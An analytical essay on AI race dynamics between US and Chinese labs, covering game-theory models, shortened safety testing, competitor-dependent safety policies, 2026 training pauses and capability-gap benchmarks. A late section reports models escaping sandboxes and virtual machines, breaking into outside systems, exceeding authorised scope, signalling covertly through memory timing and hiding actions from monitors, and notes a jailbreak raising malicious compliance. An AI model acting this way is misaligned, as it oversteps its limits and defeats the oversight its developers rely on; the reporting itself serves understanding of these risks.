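That example assumes, as the model does, that all teams feel the same enmity towards each other. If they don't, the Chinese lab may matter more than its rank suggests. Suppose the second American lab has an enmity of only 0.2 towards the leader, and the Chinese lab has an enmity of 1. The American rival then limits the leader to a safety level of 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and the Chinese rival limits it to 0.3 / 1 = 0.3. The leader has to stay within both limits, so it chooses 0.3. Cutting the Chinese lab's capability to 0.4 raises the Chinese limit to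 0.6, and the leader can then go up to 0.5, the American rival's limit. In this extension of the model, a restriction on China raises the leader's safety level only until it reaches the American rival's limit, and after that only less rivalry among American labs would raise it further.

Reducing what the losers lose can also make the leader safer. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a pledge by every developer to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. If the winner donates half and the other firms value the donations as much as their own profits, the pledge in effect halves enmity and lets the leader double its safety. If they regard the donations as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, the gain is smaller, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 and full enmity would raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. Bova and colleagues find that firms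 would often benefit from signing, especially in dangerous races, but worry that a winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

In other models, a longer lead is not always safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies two countries that can deploy a technology before they have learned to control its risks. If they are only moderately hostile, or the trailing country is not very capable, the trailing country won't use the risky technology unless it catches up. An earlier paper by the same three researchers found that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A likely reason is that a country that considers defeat as bad as disaster has little to lose by gambling. The model of Armstrong and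 colleagues does not allow for such a gamble, because the highest score always wins and a team that is far enough behind cannot win.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the risk depends on what teams know. They compared a race in which no team knows any capability, including its own, with one in which each team knows only its own and one in which everyone knows everything. Capabilities vary between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little. For two teams, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

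| What the teams know | Full enmity, µ = 2 | Half enmity, µ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams don't know even their own capability. A team without that knowledge has to choose one level of safety for every situation, so it can't cut safety only when doing so would decide the race. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take more risks, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and µ are low, as the second column shows.

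Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Emery-Xu and colleagues showed that the curse depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a higher score only raises a state's chance of winning, by an amount that depends on how decisive the race is. If the scores differ by 0.3, the higher-scoring state wins 57 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95 percent of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the older one, in which the highest score always wins.

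When luck plays a part, states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge of capabilities is usually safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the technology is a new version of an existing one, and less so when developing it requires a search through many ideas. Frontier AI partly fits both descriptions, since labs mostly enlarge and refine existing methods but sometimes find new ones, such as the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1.

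The race for the first atomic bomb shows how not knowing a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous. Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the American government to delay while scientists made more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government favoured speed partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail to build one.

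Export restrictions may make this kind of uncertainty worse. Smugglers and shell companies hide their purchases, so it is harder for Americans to judge what Chinese labs can do. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, the added uncertainty increases the risk unless the race is very decisive, though we can't tell from their model by how much.

They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the loser's carelessness matters compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival. This matters for AI because a developer in second place still builds and releases powerful models, so a longer American lead would not protect anyone from an accident with a Chinese model.

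### Dearer compute

The models above take each developer's capability as given. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), developers buy it in the form of compute, which is closer to how chip restrictions work. Each developer divides its compute between performance and safety. The result depends on three numbers: α is how strongly safety responds to the compute used for it, β is the same for performance, and θ is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves.

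If all developers are identical and pay the same price, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α / β. When a developer doubles its compute for both safety and performance, the odds of a safe outcome are multiplied by 2 to the power of α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1. With θ at 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds by 0.84. A price rise then helps, because cheap compute lets performance run ahead of the ability to make it safe. With θ at 0.5, doubling multiplies the odds by 1.19, and a price rise does harm because developers can afford less safety work.

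Export restrictions raise the price of compute mainly for one side, so cases where developers pay different prices are more relevant. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as one wants, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can make things worse, because the rivals are still close enough to push the favoured developer into a race. Denying chips to Chinese labs resembles subsidising American ones, because both change who can afford more compute. If the comparison holds, a weak or leaky restriction might be more dangerous than either a very strict one or none at all.

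The comparison is imperfect, because a restriction gives American labs no extra compute and leaves Chinese labs with less for their own safety work. Jensen and colleagues also note that the result about large subsidies holds strictly only if the size of the prize is fixed. If developers also value more advanced AI for its own sake, or want it sooner, a dominant developer will use some of its advantage to go faster.

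Which developer a government should help depends partly on who can cause a disaster. If only the winner can, helping the developer that is better at producing performance is safer than helping its rival, unless higher performance makes safety much easier to achieve. If every developer can, helping the stronger one is safer only if θ is high enough. If θ is low, the weaker developer would otherwise invest in safety, but starts to cut its safety work when that help puts its rival further ahead. If θ is very high, the best policy is to subsidise nobody.

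Supporters of export controls sometimes argue that the more careful side should have the lead. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the more careful developer reliably improves safety only if that developer believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the developer is more careful because it fears disaster more, helping its less careful rival is often safer. A reckless developer with a comfortable lead feels less pressure and spends more on safety, while a cautious developer that is behind won't cut safety much to catch up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving their model on a computer for many combinations of parameter values. They did not prove them mathematically, so there could be exceptions.

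### A leader that stops and waits

These developers each choose only once, but real labs can speed up, slow down and react to each other. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", which means slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. In the same month, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, studied when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government intervention.

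Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Meanwhile, the level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a fixed speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below this safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good. The probability of disaster per unit of time is called the hazard, and it may grow as the leader moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate of α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate of β, which is smaller. (These letters have nothing to do with the α and β of Jensen and colleagues.)

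Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, if the firms are level and on the threshold, they advance together at speed g. If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one firm is ahead, the follower races, while the leader may race a little further and then pause until safety or the follower catches up.

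When both firms pace, their profits grow at a rate of g × (α − β). When both race, profits grow at α − β but a disaster may end them. Pacing therefore costs (1 − g) × (α − β) in growth, and both firms are at least as well off pacing if

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.2, the hazard has to be at least 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is roughly a 10 percent chance of disaster per year when time is measured in years. If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally profitable.

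There is a second cutoff at (1 − g)α. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, it equals 0.3, and the two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Racing; firms that start level on the threshold don't pace for good |
| From 0.1 to 0.3 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.3 | Pacing; always racing is no longer stable |

The second cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone gives up its own growth while its rival keeps growing. Above 0.3, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between 0.1 and 0.3, both firms would earn more if both slowed down, but each will race if it expects the other to. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had kept racing.

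In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower catches up while the leader pauses. The leader accepts this if the follower will then match its pace and safety isn't too far behind. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever and keeps its lead. Fudenberg and Koh also note that if the follower slows down, pausing immediately becomes less attractive to the leader. By the same reasoning, a restriction that slows the follower could make the leader less willing to pause, because the follower would take longer to catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a weaker follower always allows the leader to be safer.

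Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms that keep pace with safety give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the first cutoff falls from 0.1 to 0.05. Patience also helps, since the worst hazards of a race may come late.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Labs use models internally before they release them, and a rival may see only the released ones. If the rival's information lags by half a year and g is 0.5, a firm that secretly races can gain a lead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before its rival notices, which is as much as it could develop in three months at full speed. In the middle region, the temptation to race secretly makes pacing impossible once the lag exceeds a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that outside evaluators who monitor research inside the labs would help.

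Information therefore has the opposite effect from what Armstrong and colleagues described. Their teams can use it only to decide how far to cut safety. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a rival that stops cooperating, and the prospect of a renewed race discourages both firms from doing so. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though states would have other reasons to race or to agree on a pause.

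### When forcing safety does harm

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) reach a more sceptical view of safety rules in *To regulate or not*, using a different kind of model. It is based on evolutionary game theory, in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate the best strategy. Safe developers spend resources on precautions and work at normal speed. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

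In a short race for a very large prize, if unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast as safe ones and everyone is unsafe, they reach the prize 1.5 times as fast but keep it only if no setback occurs. If the probability of a setback is p, they do better than a group of safe developers when 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, or p is below about 33 percent. Han and colleagues call this range the innovation zone and think forcing developers to be safe there would reduce social welfare.

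When p is above 33 percent, the group would be better off if every developer were safe. But an unsafe developer can still beat a safe one to the whole prize, so developers keep copying unsafe behaviour until p reaches about 78 percent. Regulation could solve this dilemma between the two cutoffs. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety on their own. Both cutoffs are higher if unsafe developers work faster than assumed here.

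If the prize is very far in the future, developers care more about the income they earn before then. Han and colleagues find that developers may then be more cautious than is good for them, and that a government should encourage them to take more risks.

These conclusions depend on the definitions of welfare and a setback. Welfare here is the average benefit to the developers, and in the basic version, an unsafe developer loses its own gains in a setback. Han and colleagues report that the results don't change if the participants share the setback, but the model still leaves out harm to people outside the race. A 30 percent chance of failure may be acceptable for a start-up that could lose its investment, but it would be absurd to accept that risk for faster progress if the failure killed people who had no part in the race. The model is therefore more useful for deciding how to regulate ordinary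 AI products than for judging catastrophic risks.

In the first version of the model, every developer could compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) changed this in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. In their version, when a few developers have many connections and most have only a few, unsafe behaviour becomes much less common and the need for regulation shrinks. They suggest that regulators could influence the whole population by concentrating on a small minority. But the handful of frontier labs all compete directly with each other, which looks more like the first version.

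### How well the assumptions hold

Models with two players are simpler, but the actual race has more. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams makes a disaster more likely both when teams know nobody's capabilities and when they know everybody's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs. Each would gain from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. As the number of labs grows, that share shrinks, so each lab races harder.

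In Gan's main example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the probability of catastrophe during that time is 75 percent. A common rule limiting how much compute each lab spends on making its models more capable would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the probability to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, with no limit on speed, would cut the probability only to 53.6 percent. If only one lab follows the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly. An export restriction also differs from a common rule because it limits only one side, so the other can still choose its speed.

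Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as illustrations. Gan also concludes that competition for the prize explains most of the difference between racing and the common rule, 65 percent in the main example. That result is partly built in, because Gan set the strength of the competition so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. The share also falls to 44 percent if AI is less dangerous, with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed.

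For some products, safety clearly helps sales as well as slowing development. Jensen and colleagues note that few people would buy a self-driving car that wasn't safe. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) go further in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, arguing that the ability to check and guarantee what AI does will become one of a company's best competitive advantages. But they also expect that AI systems will soon do more than people can feasibly check, and that companies will then find it profitable to deploy them unchecked. If so, competition encourages safety that customers can see, while the racing models, which assume that safety only slows a developer down, remain relevant to dangers that customers can't see or that fall on other people.

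Assuming a single prize for the first to arrive makes sense if recursive self-improvement would put the leader out of reach. Otherwise, a lab that comes second can still sell its models and a country that comes second can still use them, which makes losing less bad and so lowers enmity. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits continuously and there is no finish line, but they still race if the hazard is low enough. Removing the single prize therefore weakens the pressure to cut safety work but does not eliminate it.

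Finally, in most of these models a disaster hurts everyone. Bova and colleagues note that all firms lose equally in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, which could happen if an accident led to a complete ban on the technology. The harm from many accidents would be less evenly spread. A lab that loses customers because its AI system is faulty bears much of the harm itself, so it has reason to be careful even in a race. A government that expects the damage to fall mainly on its rival has less reason to be careful than it would in any of these models.

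## Has competition shortened safety testing in practice?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether real developers behave like those in the theoretical models, because labs rarely publish how long they test a model or why they chose a release date. Most of the public evidence of shortened testing concerns OpenAI, and it comes largely from employees and outside testers who spoke to reporters anonymously. In 2026, however, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models, and it held back a new model because it wanted more time for safety work.

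### One week for GPT-4o

In 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models rigorously. It also set up a preparedness team to measure whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon. GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the first major model to go through the new tests.

OpenAI compressed its safety testing into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry because OpenAI's leaders had already set the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week* (2024) contrasted the hurried schedule with OpenAI's promises to the White House.

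OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. Its spokesperson said the company had run extensive tests and held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the preparedness team said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but the timing was "squeezed", and recalled saying afterwards, "Let's not do it again." The team had rehearsed beforehand and agreed with management that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI also warned its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results, that the group would have little time to analyse them.

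The employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, but they objected to fitting the tests to a launch date that was already set. Nobody in the report named a rival as the reason for the date. If a rival did influence it, the timing suggests an American one, because OpenAI presented GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference and eight months before DeepSeek released R1.

### From months to days

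In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 and now sometimes had less than a week. One current tester called this reckless and said it was a time for more caution. The Financial Times had spoken to eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, so the evidence is broader than for GPT-4o.

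OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, revised the same month, every covered model goes through automated tests before release. If the Safety Advisory Group needs more evidence, slower "deep dives" follow, such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to misuse the model. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but only for dangers that evaluators already know how to measure.

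Other companies published their safety results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August. These delays mean that people use a model before outsiders can check the results, though they don't prove that a company tested too little.

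### Which rival, if any?

The two summaries of the Financial Times report that name OpenAI's rivals list different companies. City AM lists Google, Meta and xAI, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) lists DeepSeek. The difference matters because chip restrictions hold back only Chinese rivals.

OpenAI's shorter tests are more likely due to American rivals than Chinese ones. OpenAI was already hurrying its tests before DeepSeek released R1, and American labs are usually closer in capability to one another than to Chinese labs. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese models. DeepSeek may still have added to the pressure in 2025, since R1 came out three months before the Financial Times report. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that OpenAI warned the US government in March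 2025 of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". But OpenAI gave that warning to argue for policies it wanted, not to explain its testing schedule.

Even an accurate report of shorter tests doesn't prove that competition shortened them. Investors, launch dates and managers who dislike delays could also shorten tests at a company without rivals. To isolate the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare OpenAI with a similar lab under less competitive pressure, but the few frontier labs all compete with each other. The known cases are also a biased sample, because reporters are more likely to hear about a rushed test than an uneventful one, and a lab whose employees keep quiet may test even less than OpenAI did.

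Washington repeatedly tightened its chip controls between October 2022 and April 2025, but OpenAI's reported testing time still fell from six months to days. This is only a rough check on the controls' effect, because the decline might have been steeper without them. The decline is also what one would expect if OpenAI feared American rivals most.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Two companies have made their safety commitments depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards.

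OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It can then weaken its safeguards only if all of these conditions hold:

- the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change
- its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim

OpenAI reasons that safeguards on its own models prevent less harm once a dangerous model is available elsewhere. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

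The conditions limit how far labs could push each other to weaken safeguards. If two labs had the same clause, they could not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other, because each would have to remain safer than the lab it was responding to. But both could lower their safeguards to just above those of a careless third lab. The first condition is also easiest to meet when that lab has been very careless, because its model will already have created most of the risk.

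The clause applies equally to American and Chinese rivals. Powerful open-weight models could trigger it most easily, because users can remove their safeguards. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a restriction that kept Chinese labs below the High level would remove one possible reason for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards.

When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework does not repeat the three conditions for this judgment.

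Some relaxations of the rules are unrelated to competitors. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI's explanation was that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. The company began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, so the competitor clause may not be its current policy.

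In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The new version relied more on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Under that policy, a larger lead makes a pause possible but doesn't guarantee one. The closest competitor matters most, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so setting DeepSeek back would not make a pause possible if OpenAI were level with Anthropic.

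### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside the sandbox. The models found a software vulnerability that let them reach the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

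In August, OpenAI paused the training of its newest models for two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) links the pause to the escape and says the company also shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI had also found that a model in its new Astra family might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company's new monitoring system increased computing costs by about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

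A second escape followed on 20 September. A research model stuck on a search task exploited an error in the system that translates internet addresses to consult a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for two and a half hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for business customers kept running, and OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

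OpenAI used the pause to have teams of its own models attack its defences. The models escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them, and some agents exchanged information by timing their access to the processor's memory. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws, and it resumed training without live internet access. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

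Other decisions in the same months also slowed development or release:

| Company | Decision | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Held back GPT-6.1 Astra | More time to meet its safety standards |
| Anthropic | Froze some training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability | Three escapes during cybersecurity tests |
| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security concerns |

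OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg pointed to the Muse delay in September, according to ETV Bharat, while implying that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

OpenAI's pauses followed an escape or the discovery of a dangerous capability, not a change in its lead, so incidents explain their timing better than a comfortable lead does. OpenAI's own rules also contributed to the August pause, because its framework already required safeguards during the development of Critical models.

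America's lead over China may still have made the pauses easier to accept, since the lead was several months and the pauses together lasted about 25 days. The disadvantage against American rivals was potentially larger, though Anthropic was slowing some of its own work after similar incidents. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company didn't know whether other labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in emphasising this disadvantage, because it is asking for shared standards that would also bind its competitors.

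OpenAI was under other pressures too. On 11 September, before the second escape, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a coordinated pause with his staff. Employees had resigned, and former researchers had issued public warnings. OpenAI was also so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that short of compute loses less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve customers. But OpenAI also used a lot of compute to attack its own defences, so the shortage can't be the whole explanation.

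Anthropic said its decision to delay training new models by six weeks was independent of any security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These decisions are consistent with the earlier reports because the purpose of safety testing has changed. The 2024 and 2025 reports concerned tests before a public release. By November 2026, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before it went to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says these requirements slow the company's releases. A lab can therefore shorten one test while spending more time on safety overall.

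### The record of Chinese labs

Chinese labs publish less about safety than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, according to Anthropic. None had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. A lab can test a model without publishing the results, so these counts are better evidence of how open the labs are than of how much testing they do.

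Tests by outsiders provide more direct evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated version of R1. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. An independent assessment published in April 2026 found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear matters far less often than American frontier models did.

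Anthropic, which relays all these findings, has a stake in tighter controls, and CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS. The difference between 94 and 8 percent is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but it measures how well safeguards resist an attack, not how long a lab tested them. DeepSeek may not have looked for the weakness, or may have found it and released the model anyway. Labs that publish their weights also have less reason to invest in safeguards that users can remove.

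Competition could explain part of the gap, since Chinese labs are trying to catch up with American labs and win customers from each other. The chip shortage could also leave them less compute for safety work, since monitoring alone added about 20 percent to OpenAI's computing costs.

Chinese law requires some checks before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, providers of AI services offered to the public that can influence opinion must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. The assessments concentrate on illegal and politically sensitive content, so a model could pass and still help someone make a weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that more researchers in China's labs and policy community now worry about AI safety, but says their concern has not yet led to practices equal to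 those of American labs.

### The rival as an argument against regulation

Competition can also weaken safety work indirectly, by persuading governments not to require it. American officials have often cited the race to argue against regulation. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, supporters said the United States would lose the AI race to China without the ban.

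Companies make similar arguments. Google told the government in March 2025 that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg, used the race to argue for speed, calling for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. Weeks later, he cited his own company's safety delay.

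Competition with China is used as an argument against slowing AI development even when America is ahead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, based his call for pacing partly on the Hugging Face incident. Trump responded that AI needed only a smart president to keep it in check. "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," he said. He treated the lead as something to protect and showed no interest in using it to make time for safety work.

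*Mutually Assured Deregulation* disputes that safety rules would make America lose the race. It argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and often help innovation, though much of the research behind this claim concerns environmental regulation. OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that some safety measures do slow development, since the company says they do and its monitoring uses compute. The stronger reply to worries about losing the race is that these measures may be worth the delay.

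There is less evidence of Chinese officials citing America to argue against safety rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the same competitive logic limits regulation in both countries. It also cites the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who found that Beijing used its crackdown on internet companies to push them towards core technologies such as AI. In that case the state used regulation to make companies compete harder.

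China's rules on checks before release also make the American argument less convincing, because they were already in force while the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But the Chinese checks mostly concern content, so tests for catastrophic risks might slow developers more.

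## Have the restrictions slowed the development of Chinese models?

On most tests of general ability, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. The chip restrictions probably explain part of this gap, but nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them, so researchers rely on indirect evidence. Some of the most useful evidence comes from November 2026, when the rules suddenly became much stricter.

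### How researchers measure the gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average. The gap has varied between 4 and 14 months.

New models appear every few weeks or months and rarely have identical scores, so the size of the gap depends on which American model a Chinese one is compared with. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, which put it between two successive American frontier models, OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6 in September 2024) and o1 (142.7 in December). R1 was a little over four months behind o1-mini and one month behind o1. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, instead draws smooth trend lines through both sets of models and measures the distance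 between them.

A gap in months can shrink while the difference in ability remains large. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of which are Chinese, had been an average of four months and 8 points on the index behind the best closed models. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 8 points is about seven months of progress at the usual rate. The two figures may differ because American labs advanced unusually fast in those months. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Moonshot's K3 model of July 2026 was six months behind, a smaller gap than earlier Chinese models had, but said that each month now brings more progress.

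CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, uses a method from school exams to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty. A model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every additional 200 points of ability triple its odds. In April 2026, CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than 12 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

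DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months. DeepSeek chose which tests to report, while CAISI committed to its selection in advance and included unpublished tests, which are better evidence because developers can tune a model to public ones, deliberately or not. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on problems from a high-school mathematics competition. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 78 percent.

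CAISI belongs to the department that writes the export rules, so a foreign government's tests of some of the same models are a useful check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only their skill at cyberattacks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, V4 Pro did as well on 70 short tasks as an American model released five months earlier. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the same tasks. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

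AISI warned that open models might not match the latest American advances as quickly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test the two institutes published in July, supports the warning. One part measured how far models could get in turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76 percent and K3 averaged 32 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models reached the most severe level, full control of the target, in 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did not reach it in any.

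The company Artificial Analysis publishes another combined index. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47 in late November 2026. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index a month earlier. The two results may not be comparable, because Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, and GPT-6 Astra may not have been the best American model. The November rule can't explain the 18-point difference, because it was only a week old and could hardly have affected models that developers had already trained.

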